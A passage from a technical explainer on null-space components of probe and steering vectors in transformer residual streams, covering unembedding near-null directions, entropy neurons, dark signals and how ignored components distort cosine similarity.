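# Null-space components of probe and steering vectors in transformer residual streams

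## What is a null-space component of a concept vector?

A transformer language model, the type of neural network behind systems such as GPT and Llama, stores its working state as a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. Each vector is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Researchers often pick out a direction in that space, called a concept vector, and treat it as representing a concept such as truthfulness or refusal. A later step in the network may multiply its input by a matrix that sends part of the concept vector to zero. That part is the vector's null-space component. It adds to the vector's length and changes its angle to other vectors, but adds nothing to the matrix's output.

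### The residual stream and its readers

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual picture of how a transformer handles these vectors. The model turns each token into a starting vector, its embedding. Each layer then computes an output from the current vectors and adds it to them. The residual stream is the running total at each token position. It does no computing of its own, and at any depth it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the earlier layers.

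A layer has two blocks. The first, attention, moves information between token positions. It consists of several heads, each of which multiplies the residual stream by query, key and value matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much one position draws on another, and the value matrix determines what moves across. The second block is an MLP, a small feedforward network. It multiplies the residual stream by an input matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies again by an output matrix, the down-projection. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the full arithmetic.

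Here, a reader is anything that takes the residual stream as input, such as a single query matrix, a whole MLP or the unembedding. Most readers first rescale the vector in a normalisation step, which the definitions below omit.

### Probes, steering vectors and cosines

Researchers get concept vectors in two main ways. One is to train a linear probe. They run the model on labelled texts, record its activations (the internal vectors) at some layer, and fit a linear classifier to them. The classifier classifies the concept as present in an activation $h$ when $w^\top h + b > 0$. The weight vector $w$ is the probe direction.

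The other way is to build a steering vector, which changes what the model does. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes the common recipe for refusal. The steering vector $r$ is the average activation on prompts that the model refuses minus the average on prompts that it answers. While the model runs, $h$ is replaced with $h + \lambda r$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. Such differences of means can also serve as probes, as in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023).

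People usually compare two concept vectors by their cosine similarity, $u^\top v / (\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)$, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In high dimensions, unrelated vectors have a cosine similarity very close to 0. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a baseline of about 0.03 for random vectors in the 768-dimensional residual stream of GPT-2 Small, and by comparison treats a similarity of 0.78 between two directions from different methods as high.

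### Splitting a vector in two

The null space of a matrix $W$ is the set of vectors that $W$ maps to zero. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) writes this set as $\mathcal{N}(W) = \{v : Wv = 0\}$. If a reader multiplies an activation $h$ by $W$, adding a null-space vector $v$ to $h$ doesn't change the product, because $W(h+v) = Wh + Wv = Wh$.

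The row space of $W$ consists of every weighted sum of its rows. Each vector in the row space is perpendicular to each vector in the null space, and between them the two fill the whole space. So any concept vector splits in exactly one way:

$$v = v_{\text{null}} + v_{\text{row}}, \qquad v_{\text{row}} = W^{+}W\,v, \qquad v_{\text{null}} = (I - W^{+}W)\,v.$$

Here $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$, and $W^{+}W$ projects onto the row space of $W$. If $W$ has $d$ columns and $r$ linearly independent rows, its null space has $d - r$ dimensions. A large null space is normal for a single reader. For example, the query matrix of a GPT-2 Small attention head has 64 rows and 768 columns, so its null space has at least 704 dimensions.

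For example, let reader A have one row, $W_A = (1, 2, 2)$, and let the concept vector be $v = (5, 0, 2)$. Because $W_A$ has a single row, the projection of $v$ onto the row space is that row times $W_A v / \lVert W_A\rVert^2 = 9/9 = 1$. So $v_{\text{row}} = (1, 2, 2)$, and subtracting it from $v$ gives $v_{\text{null}} = (4, -2, 0)$. We then add each piece in turn to an activation $h = (1, 1, 0)$. The last column is for a second reader, B, with $W_B = (0, 1, 0)$.

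| Added to $h$ | New activation | Output of reader A | Output of reader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| $v$ | (6, 1, 2) | 12 | 1 |
| $v_{\text{row}}$ | (2, 3, 2) | 12 | 3 |
| $v_{\text{null}}$ | (5, −1, 0) | 3 | −1 |

The vector $v$ and its row-space component $v_{\text{row}}$ have identical effects on reader A, because the null-space component $v_{\text{null}}$ has no effect on it. Yet the cosine between $v$ and $v_{\text{row}}$ is only 0.56, because $v_{\text{null}}$ is longer than $v_{\text{row}}$, with squared length 20 against 9.

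### Null for which reader?

A vector's null-space component is defined only relative to a particular reader, as reader B shows. All of $v$ lies in B's null space, so adding $v$ leaves B's output at 1. But if $v$ is split into its two components for reader A, adding one alone raises B's output by 2, and adding the other alone lowers it by 2. Dropping the component of $v$ that has no effect on A therefore changes B's output.

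Makelov and colleagues looked for directions in GPT-2 Small's residual stream after layer 8 that every later component maps to zero, and found none. There was not even a direction that the query matrices of all later attention heads map to zero. So they chose a narrower reader, three attention heads that earlier work had tied to the task they were studying. Stacked, the three query matrices have 192 rows, which leaves a null space of 576 dimensions. A component in that null space is null for those three heads' queries, but any other head may respond to it.

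The label also depends on the level of detail. Applying reader A to $v_{\text{null}}$ gives $1\times4 + 2\times(-2) + 2\times0$, which is zero because the 4 and −4 cancel. Grant and colleagues point out that a vector can leave the matrix product unchanged while changing the individual multiplications within it. Similarly, a change may cancel out by the end of a long stretch of network but still affect a layer halfway through.

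Nonlinear components that read from the residual stream require a broader definition. Grant and colleagues define the behavioural null space of a function $\psi$ over a set of inputs $X$ as the vectors $v$ for which $\psi(x+v) = \psi(x)$ at every $x$ in $X$. This set need not be a subspace. For example, suppose a unit that outputs zero for any negative input receives −1. Adding 0.5 leaves the output at zero, but adding 2, a larger step in the same direction, makes it nonzero.

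A common shortcut is to replace the function with its Jacobian $J$, the matrix of first derivatives of the output with respect to the activation at one input. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) use this approximation in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. If $Jv_0 = 0$, then steering with $v + v_0$ has the same first-order effect on the logits as steering with $v$. This holds for small changes to the activation near that input.

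### Other things that go by the same name

Papers use "null space" to mean three different things. One is the set of directions that a reader maps to zero, as above. In work on editing and steering, it often means the directions that a collection of activations does not occupy. In work on removing concepts, it means the directions that do not affect a trained probe's output.

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) is the standard example from editing. It changes facts stored in a model by adding a matrix $\Delta$ to an MLP's down-projection. To protect other facts, it collects the down-projection's input vectors for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix $K_0$, and requires $\Delta K_0 = 0$. The edit then cannot alter the output for any of those vectors. The "null space" here is the set of directions orthogonal to every column of $K_0$. Real data leave almost no directions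 exactly orthogonal, so *AlphaEdit* also includes any direction whose eigenvalue in $K_0K_0^\top$ is below 0.01. Sheng and colleagues apply the idea to steering, using activations from harmless prompts in place of $K_0$.

The model may still respond to a push along an empty direction. Suppose every natural activation in the worked example had a third coordinate of zero. The direction $(0,0,1)$ would be empty, but reader A would still respond to it with a weight of 2. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, only a few dozen directions exceed *AlphaEdit*'s threshold, so the method's "null space" is nearly the entire activation space. Successful edits go through directions in that space, so the model can hardly be ignoring them.

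The two meanings are easy to confuse. Venkatesh and Kurapath prove their result about the null space of the Jacobian, but estimate the size of that null space from how activations vary over 200 prompts. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they count 59 directions with noticeable variation, out of 4,096. If they took one activation per prompt, the count could not have exceeded 200, because 200 vectors span at most 200 directions. The remaining directions have low variance, but Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not directly verify that these directions make up the Jacobian's null space.

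The use of a probe's null space comes from concept erasure, which aims to remove a concept from a representation. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) trains a linear classifier to predict a concept, such as gender, from word vectors, then projects every vector onto the classifier's null space. This makes that classifier useless, but other linear classifiers may still work, so the method trains a new one on the projected vectors and repeats the process. After 35 rounds, the accuracy of a linear classifier had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, though a small nonlinear network could still predict gender with 85% accuracy. *LEACE* (2023) replaced the repeated training with a closed-form solution.

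The "reader" in this case is a classifier that the researchers built, not part of the model. A two-class probe has a single weight vector, so its null space includes all but one dimension, and with them most of what the model uses. From here on, "null space" means the directions that a named part of the model maps to zero, unless stated otherwise.

### Patching

Researchers test whether a direction matters to a model by intervening on it, and their basic tool is activation patching. In an example from Makelov and colleagues, researchers run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation at some site. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing the activation at that site with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris", the site probably carries the information about which landmark the prompt names. Replacing the entire activation in this way is called whole-state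 patching.

Subspace patching swaps only the activation's projection onto chosen directions. For one direction, with $v$ a vector of length 1, patching from input A into input B gives

$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B)\,v.$$

The bracket measures how far apart the two inputs' activations are along $v$. The patch moves $h_B$ by that distance along $v$ and leaves the component perpendicular to $v$ unchanged. If the activations do not differ along $v$, the patch has no effect. If $v$ lies in the null space of everything downstream, the patch changes the activation but not the output.

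*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction to patch. The researcher first writes down a simple algorithm that the network might be following, with an intermediate variable. In one of the paper's tasks, the network receives four items, $w$, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and must determine whether $(w = x)$ has the same truth value as $(y = z)$. The variable is whether $w$ equals $x$. The algorithm predicts what the answer should become if that variable took the value it has on another input. DAS then rotates the activation with an orthogonal matrix, replaces a chosen number of the rotated coordinates with those from the other input, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts the rotation until the network's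 answers match the predictions, while the network's weights stay frozen.

The score for DAS is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches that produce the predicted answer. Geiger and colleagues reached 100% on the equality task. The training objective depends only on the final answers, so DAS can return any direction that produces the right ones, regardless of the mechanism.

Accuracy can miss a patch's effect, because a patch can shift a model's scores a lot without changing its top answer. Many studies therefore report the logit difference, which is the score of one candidate answer minus the score of another and equals the log of the odds between them. Makelov and colleagues use unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands some milk to somebody. The model should complete the sentence with "Mary". GPT-2 Small's logit difference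 between the right name and the wrong one averages about 3.5, or odds of roughly 33 to 1. Halving that difference would cut the odds to about 6 to 1, and the model would still favor "Mary". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) adds that the logit difference cancels out anything that raises both names' scores equally, and that it is close to a linear function of the residual stream.

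Makelov and colleagues use two more terms. A causally disconnected direction is one along which the activation can take any value without changing the output. A dormant direction is one along which natural inputs barely differ, but moving the activation along it would change the output. They build a network with three hidden units that has one direction of each kind.

Causal disconnection is a stronger condition than a zero derivative, which *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) calls being disconnected "to first order". A null-space component is causally disconnected when the reader that defines the null space is the only route by which the activations affect the rest of the model. This is true of an MLP's hidden activations, which affect the rest of the model only through the down-projection. In GPT-2 Small, that matrix maps 3,072 dimensions to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the MLP's hidden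 space are causally disconnected. The residual stream has many readers, so a component that is null for one of them may still affect the model through another.

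## Which directions in the residual stream does a transformer ignore?

A transformer as a whole ignores almost no directions in the residual stream. In a model that uses LayerNorm, there is one direction that no reader responds to. In a model that uses the newer RMSNorm, the architecture doesn't guarantee any. Individual readers can ignore more. An attention head's query matrix ignores most of the residual stream exactly, and the unembedding nearly ignores a few directions. Several experiments show that those few directions still affect the model.

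### The unembedding

The unembedding in GPT-2 Small maps 768 numbers to 50,257 logits. A matrix with more rows than columns has an exact null space only if its columns happen to be linearly dependent. *Liar, Liar* (Gupta, 2026) reports that the unembeddings of released models such as Llama-2-7B have linearly independent columns. Any nonzero change to the input of these unembeddings therefore changes at least one logit.

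It may not change any logit by much, though. A singular value decomposition splits the input space into perpendicular directions and gives each one a singular value, the factor by which the matrix stretches a vector along it. A direction is exactly null if its singular value is zero, and null for most practical purposes if the value is tiny. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the singular values of GPT-2 Small's unembedding drop sharply to nearly zero around the 755th of 768. The paper treats the bottom 12 directions, 1.6% of the dimensions, as the unembedding's effective null space. It uses the bottom 40 of 4,096 for LLaMA2 7B and, by convention rather than from a measured drop, the bottom 1% for five other models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi and Gemma families.

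Later work suggests that the sharp drop is not universal. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, examined ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families. The models' singular values mostly decline smoothly to the smallest, although the Qwen models have some near zero. When the decline is smooth, any boundary for the effective null space is arbitrary. Training choices may explain some of the difference between models. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout, which randomly zeroes activations during training. The version with dropout had lower singular values, and the gap was widest for about the ten smallest.

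A change that has a small effect on the logits can have a large effect on the prediction. In each of ten models, Xu replaced the final state's component in the bottom 5% of singular directions with its average over other documents, and compared this with random changes of the same length. In all ten, the replacement moved the logits less than the random changes did but changed the predicted probabilities and the loss several times as much.

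This happens because the distance between logit vectors weights every token in the vocabulary equally, while the prediction depends on the few plausible ones. Suppose a model splits its prediction evenly between "cup" and "glass". Raising one logit by $\epsilon$ and lowering the other by $\epsilon$ gives a squared logit distance of $2\epsilon^2$ and changes the prediction by about $\epsilon^2/2$, measured by KL divergence. Doing the same to two very unlikely tokens gives the same logit distance but almost no change in the prediction. Xu found that the bottom 5% of directions carry several times their proportional share of the difference between the two leading candidates' unembedding vectors.

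The documents behind this average varied a lot. The bottom-5% change had the larger effect on the prediction in only 47 to 68% of documents, depending on the model, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the excess loss. The bottom 5% is also a wider band than the one in GPT-2 Small. It would contain 38 directions in a model with 768 dimensions, so the result does not show that the last dozen matter. Still, it shows that a small singular value is weak evidence that a direction is safe to discard.

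In Xu's models, the bottom 5% of directions hold more than 5% of the variance of the late-layer states, so they are not low-variance directions.

### Exceptions that follow from the architecture

Moving a vector along the all-ones direction, $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$, doesn't change the output of LayerNorm, whatever the trained weights are. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates from each coordinate, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies learned weights and biases. Moving along the all-ones direction adds the same number to every coordinate, and subtracting the average removes it. GPT-2 applies LayerNorm before every component that reads from the residual stream, so a change along this direction has no effect on the model's computation. Stolfo and colleagues rely on this when they prepare a model for analysis by deleting the all-ones component from the weights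 that write to the residual stream, which leaves the model's output the same.

RMSNorm, the version used in Llama and Qwen models, divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates without first subtracting their mean. Adding 5 to each coordinate of $(1, 2, 6)$ gives $(6, 7, 11)$. LayerNorm centres both vectors to $(-2, -1, 3)$, so it gives the same output for both. RMSNorm turns them into roughly $(0.27, 0.54, 1.62)$ and $(0.72, 0.84, 1.33)$.

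Both normalisations cancel a rescaling of the final state. Doubling every coordinate also doubles the number that the normalisation divides by, so the logits stay the same, apart from a tiny effect of the constant that prevents division by zero. Rescaling has no other effect only at the end of the model. If we double the residual stream halfway through, the next block receives the same normalised input and computes the same output, but adds it to a vector twice as long. The block's contribution is then half as large relative to the rest of the stream.

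The softmax provides a third exception, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A residual-stream direction would have exactly this effect only if the unembedding gave it the same value for every token, and with 50,257 tokens and 768 coordinates, such a direction need not exist. Some directions might come close, so Stolfo et al. and Xu both subtract the average over tokens from the unembedding before computing its singular values.

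### Entropy neurons

A few neurons in the last MLP of GPT-2 Small have large output weights, even though training penalises large weights. But what they add to the residual stream barely changes the logits. Stolfo and colleagues found that these neurons write almost exclusively into the effective null space. Earlier work had named them entropy neurons because they affect the entropy of the output distribution, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over tokens.

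They do this through the final normalisation. Write the final state as $a + n$, where $n$ lies in the effective null space and $a$ is perpendicular to it. Leaving out biases, and folding the learned weights into $W_U$, the logits are approximately

$$\frac{\sqrt{d}\;W_U\,a}{\sqrt{\lVert a\rVert^2 + \lVert n\rVert^2}}.$$

The vector $n$ no longer appears in the numerator, but it still increases the denominator. Making $n$ longer therefore shrinks all the logits by the same factor, which flattens the output distribution without changing the ranking of the tokens. For example, if $n$ grows from zero to three quarters of the length of $a$, the denominator rises by 25%. A logit difference of 3.5 between two tokens then falls to 2.8, and the odds between them fall from about 33 to 1 to about 16 to 1.

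To test whether entropy neurons act through the LayerNorm scale, Stolfo and colleagues set a neuron's activation to its average value and measured the change in loss twice, once with the scale allowed to change and once with it held fixed. The two measurements hardly differed for 100 randomly chosen neurons but differed substantially for six entropy neurons. Rescaling accounted for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% in the Pythia and Gemma models.

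Entropy neurons can have a large effect on a model's output entropy. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each repeated once. When they stopped one entropy neuron from rising above its first-copy average during the second copy, the entropy fell by up to 70%. The neuron apparently raises the loss slightly when the model is right and lowers it a lot when the model is confidently wrong. In GPT-2 Medium, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that removing three such neurons lowered the entropy by over 3% while changing the loss by only 0.1%. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that the base and post-trained versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have largely the same entropy neurons.

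Adding a steering vector with a large component in the effective null space may make the model less confident for reasons unrelated to any concept.

### Dark signals

A vector added at an earlier layer has a second way to affect the output, through the layers in between. Gupta writes the first-order change in the logits as

$$\Delta \ell \approx \tilde{W} v + \tilde{W} M v.$$

Here $\tilde{W}$ combines the unembedding with the derivative of the final normalisation, and $M$ gives what the later layers add to the residual stream in response to $v$. If $v$ is in the null space of the unembedding, the first term vanishes, but the second may not.

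The best-known example comes from *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024), which studied the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values in the unembeddings of LLaMA2 models. Cancedda called whatever lies in these directions "dark", after dark matter. Removing the dark component from the residual stream after an early layer of LLaMA2 13B raised the loss more than removing the same number of random directions, which suggests that the model uses the dark component.

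The dark component supports attention sinks. An attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention over the tokens, even when it has no useful information to move. Heads usually put the excess on the first token, a marker that begins every text. In LLaMA2 13B, an early MLP writes a very long and almost entirely dark vector at that position, which makes the marker a target for the excess attention. The vector stays there until the last few layers erase it. Because the vector is dark, whatever the heads copy from that position should interfere little with the next-token prediction.

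Cancedda then swapped dark components between texts at matching positions. Because the first token is identical in every text, the swap disturbed every position except the first, and it caused no comparable jump in loss. Removing the dark component from the first token alone did cause the jump. Cancedda concluded that the primary function of the dark directions is to make attention sinks possible.

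That conclusion now looks too narrow. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) left the first token alone and swapped dark components at the other positions, in four consecutive layers at a time. The loss on ordinary text stayed close to normal for most groups of layers, which agrees with Cancedda's result. But when the input to Qwen3-8B was a string of random tokens followed by a copy of the same string, the model's accuracy on the copy dropped by up to 95%. As a control, they swapped components from the middle of the spectrum, choosing enough directions to do equal damage on ordinary text, and accuracy on the copy remained largely intact.

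Another test used passages that contradict what the model has memorised. Without intervention, Qwen3-8B preferred the passage's answer in 88% of cases on one dataset. Shuffling the dark components between positions in layers 20 to 23 cut this to 22%, compared with 81% for the control. Accuracy on factual questions with no passage barely changed. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same intervention caused a smaller drop, from 83% to 65%. Cancedda's swap probably missed the dark components' role in using context because it measured average loss, which can change little even when a model loses much of that ability.

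Entropy neurons may be involved here too. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that removing them switches a model between answering from the prompt and answering from memory more often than removing random sets of neurons does.

The same analysis applies to the matrices that read from the residual stream inside the layers. Some transformers have massive activations, a few coordinates with values far larger than the rest. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) attributes them to "read-blindness", meaning that the model writes these values in directions its reading matrices barely respond to. The paper uses approximate null spaces, arguing that exact ones are brittle in trained matrices.

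### Steering vectors that decode to nonsense

Researchers often interpret a vector by passing it through the unembedding and looking at which tokens score highest. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) shows that this can fail badly for function vectors. A function vector is the average activation on prompts with worked examples of a task, minus the average on prompts without them. Nadaf built them for 12 tasks, such as forming plurals or naming capitals, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Steering with some of the vectors produced the right answer more than 90% of the time, yet their top 50 tokens were fragments like "aber" and "oman". Correct answers made up 0.3% to 3.5% of those tokens on average, depending on the model.

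Nadaf also applied the unembedding to the models' ordinary activations at each layer, a technique known as the logit lens. In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked even though the logit lens showed almost no trace of the answer at any layer. The starkest case was the capitals task in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering at layer 4 reached 88% accuracy but the right answer was among the lens's top ten tokens at most 5.6% of the time. A small nonlinear probe recovered the answer in five of the ten cases, so in those five the activations contained the information in a form that the unembedding does not decode.

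This is good evidence for the route through later layers. It is weaker evidence about null spaces, because Nadaf's vectors may still change many logits for tokens irrelevant to the answer. Nadaf does not measure how much of each vector lies in the unembedding's effective null space.

### All the readers together

Counting dimensions suggests that every direction in the residual stream, including the unembedding's near-null directions, affects at least one component that reads from the stream. A direction is null for several matrices only if it is null for the matrix made by stacking them, and each added row can shrink the null space by one dimension. The shapes of the matrices in GPT-2 Small give the following minimum sizes for the null space.

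| Reader | Rows × columns | Null dimensions guaranteed by the shape |
|---|---|---|
| Queries of one attention head | 64 × 768 | 704 of 768 |
| Queries of three heads | 192 × 768 | 576 of 768 |
| Queries of all 12 heads in a layer | 768 × 768 | none |
| Input matrix of one MLP | 3,072 × 768 | none |
| Unembedding | 50,257 × 768 | none |
| Down-projection of one MLP, reading its hidden activations | 768 × 3,072 | 2,304 of 3,072 |

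One layer's queries are enough to remove the guarantee of a shared null direction. Such a direction could still exist by chance, but Makelov and colleagues found none after layer 8, even when they considered only the later query matrices. The heads in the three remaining layers have 2,304 query rows in total.

This seems to conflict with the fact that GPT-2 Small certainly ignores the all-ones direction. The likely explanation is that the check covered only the matrices, not the LayerNorms in front of them. A query matrix on its own may respond to the all-ones direction, but LayerNorm removes that component before the matrix is applied. The residual stream then has one dimension out of 768 that the model ignores completely, and that dimension contains on average about 0.13% of a random vector's squared length.

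An MLP's hidden layer, by contrast, has a large exact null space, because only the down-projection takes it as input and that matrix maps it to far fewer dimensions. In GPT-2 Small, the null space makes up at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions, and the component of a random hidden vector in that null space has about 87% of the vector's length. LLaMA2 7B maps 11,008 hidden dimensions to 4,096, which leaves a null space of at least 6,912 dimensions, or 63%. Since the down-projection is linear, adding a null-space vector of any size to the hidden layer leaves the MLP's output unchanged for every input.

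### When the null space depends on the input

Readers of the residual stream are rarely that simple, because each has a normalisation in front of it and often a nonlinear function behind it. The usual substitute for a matrix is the Jacobian. For RMSNorm, Gupta gives the Jacobian at a state $z$ as

$$J(z) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\left(I - \frac{z z^\top}{d\,\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\lVert z\rVert^2/d + \varepsilon},$$

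where $\gamma$ holds the learned weights and $\varepsilon$ is the tiny constant. Multiplying $J(z)$ by $z$ gives almost exactly zero, which is the rescaling exception again. But $z$ is different for every input, so this null direction is too, and no fixed concept vector can lie along all of them. LayerNorm's Jacobian has an extra term that removes the all-ones direction at every $z$, and that is why the all-ones direction can serve as a fixed exception.

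A first-order analysis can miss the effect of entropy neurons on the logits. If the final state has no component in the unembedding's effective null space, adding a vector $n$ from that space has essentially no first-order effect on the logits, because $n$ is perpendicular to the state and the state's length grows only with the square of the step. Adding an $n$ with 1% of the state's length makes the state 0.005% longer, but an $n$ with 75% of its length makes it 25% longer, which is enough to halve the odds in the earlier example. If the state already contains some of $n$, adding more does have a first-order effect, so the same vector can be null to first order at one input but not at another.

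Which query directions an attention head ignores depends on the input. The head's softmax takes one score per token, and only the differences between scores affect its output. Ten tokens give nine independent differences, so with the keys held fixed, at most nine of the 64 query dimensions can change where the head attends. The text determines which dimensions these are, and a longer text usually adds more.

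In an MLP whose units output zero for negative inputs, inactive units contribute nothing to the Jacobian, which can enlarge the null space. A different prompt or a large enough step activates different units, so a Jacobian computed at one prompt is little help in predicting the effect of a strong steering vector at another.

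## How does an ignored component change cosine similarity?

A component that a reader ignores can make two vectors with the same effect on that reader look unrelated by cosine similarity, or make two vectors with opposite effects look alike. The size of the distortion depends on how much of each vector the reader ignores and on whether the ignored parts point the same way.

### The formula

Split two concept vectors $u$ and $v$ into row-space and null-space components for the same reader. Every row-space vector is perpendicular to every null-space vector, so the cross terms in the dot product vanish:

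$$u^\top v = u_{\text{row}}^\top v_{\text{row}} + u_{\text{null}}^\top v_{\text{null}}.$$

Let $f_1$ be the null share of $u$, meaning the fraction of its squared length that lies in the null-space component, and let $f_2$ be the null share of $v$. The null-space component of $u$ then has length $\sqrt{f_1}\,\lVert u\rVert$, and the row-space component has length $\sqrt{1-f_1}\,\lVert u\rVert$. Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives

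$$\cos(u,v) = \sqrt{(1-f_1)(1-f_2)}\;\cos(u_{\text{row}},v_{\text{row}}) + \sqrt{f_1 f_2}\;\cos(u_{\text{null}},v_{\text{null}}).$$

If two vectors each have a fraction $f$ of their squared norm in the reader's null space, their cosine similarity is $1-f$ times the cosine between their row-space parts plus $f$ times the cosine between their null-space parts. Only the row-space parts affect the reader's output.

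| Null share of each vector | Cosine of row-space parts | Cosine of null-space parts | Cosine of whole vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | −1 | 1 | 0.8 |

Two vectors with identical row-space parts have the same effect on the reader, but their cosine is only 0.25 if three quarters of each vector's squared norm is in the null space and the null parts are perpendicular. With the same null shares, vectors whose row-space parts are perpendicular can have a cosine of 0.75. If the null share is 0.9, two vectors can have a cosine of 0.8 even though their row-space parts point in opposite directions.

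The formula also shows that a high cosine between two vectors guarantees a positive cosine between their row-space parts only if it exceeds $\sqrt{f_1 f_2}$. If half of each vector's squared norm lies in the null space, an overall cosine of 0.95 means that the row-space cosine is at least 0.9. If that share is 97%, the row-space cosine could be as low as −0.67.

An ignored component matters most for parts of the model that read from only a small subspace of the residual stream. On average, about 92% of a random vector's squared length lies in the null space for the queries of one GPT-2 Small attention head, compared with only 0.13% for the model as a whole.

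### The baseline for unrelated vectors

The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. For vectors of length 1, the cosine is a sum of $d$ products, one per coordinate, each with mean zero and variance $1/d^2$. The products are uncorrelated, so their sum has variance $1/d$. With 768 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.036 and the average absolute cosine is about 0.03, which Makelov and colleagues use as a baseline. With 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.016.

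Cosine similarities between random vectors vary more when only their row-space components are compared, because those components have fewer dimensions. The query matrix of a GPT-2 Small head has a row space of at most 64 dimensions, so the standard deviation is at least 0.125. A cosine of 0.2 between two row-space components is therefore unremarkable, but between whole vectors it would be more than five standard deviations from zero.

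Conversely, two vectors that are identical for that head and random otherwise would have a cosine of only about 0.08, which is easy to dismiss as noise.

Real concept vectors are not random, however, and they often share large parts for reasons unrelated to the concepts.

### Where shared parts come from

Concept vectors can share a component because they all contain the layer's mean activation. This happens when each vector is an average of activations over texts about one concept, with nothing subtracted. If the mean has nine times the squared length of each concept-specific part, and those parts are perpendicular to the mean and to each other, every pair of vectors has a cosine similarity of 0.9.

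Taking the difference between two class averages cancels the overall mean, but it can introduce another component that steering vectors share. If two steering vectors subtract the average activation on the same neutral prompts, both contain the negative of that average. When the two positive averages and the neutral average, all measured from the overall mean, are equally long and mutually perpendicular, the steering vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Similarly, if a prompt template adds an instruction to the start of all the positive prompts but none of the negative ones, each difference includes the instruction's effect on the activations. Probes can also overlap, for instance in weights that only cancel noise.

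The model may still use the shared part. An instruction template, for example, may well affect the output, so a researcher has to test the shared part on a specific reader before treating it as null.

### Rogue dimensions

A few very large coordinates can also dominate the cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied this in 768-dimensional versions of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. Earlier work had found surprisingly high cosines between activations for randomly chosen words, especially in late layers. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they calculated each coordinate's average contribution over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia.

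In GPT-2's last layer, the average cosine similarity was 0.885, and three coordinates accounted for 97% of it. In two late layers of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for more than 99%. These "rogue dimensions" also largely determined which pairs looked similar. After the top three coordinates were removed from GPT-2's last layer, the new cosine similarities explained only 23% of the variance in the original ones.

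Timkey and van Schijndel then set each coordinate to zero in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the rogue dimensions, which dominated the cosine, barely changed the predictions. These dimensions were not null, since removing one often had more effect than removing an ordinary dimension, but their share of the cosine was far larger than their share of the influence on predictions. This mismatch was milder in BERT.

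The test covered only the last four layers. It zeroed LayerNorm's learned weight and bias for a coordinate, but LayerNorm still used that coordinate to calculate the scale. The test could therefore miss an effect like that of the entropy neurons, which act through the scale.

Later work suggests that such coordinates matter more in earlier layers. The rogue dimensions took unusual values mainly on full stops and on the first token. The first-token values may reflect the same phenomenon as the attention-sink vector that Cancedda found there in LLaMA2. If so, their small effect in the last few layers is expected, because those layers erase that vector. This link is an inference, since the two studies used different models. The "read-blindness" account of massive activations would also fit.

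Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardisation, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. This brought the cosines between words closer to human similarity ratings in nearly every layer. Subtracting the mean alone helped in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also vary a lot. However, standardisation rescales coordinates by how much they vary, not by how much the model uses them, so it would magnify a coordinate that hardly varies even if no part of the model read it.

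### A cosine depends on an inner product

Standardisation works by changing the inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors that defines lengths and angles. The usual cosine is based on $u^\top v$, which gives every coordinate the same weight. Any symmetric matrix $G$ for which $u^\top G u$ is positive for every nonzero $u$ gives an alternative:

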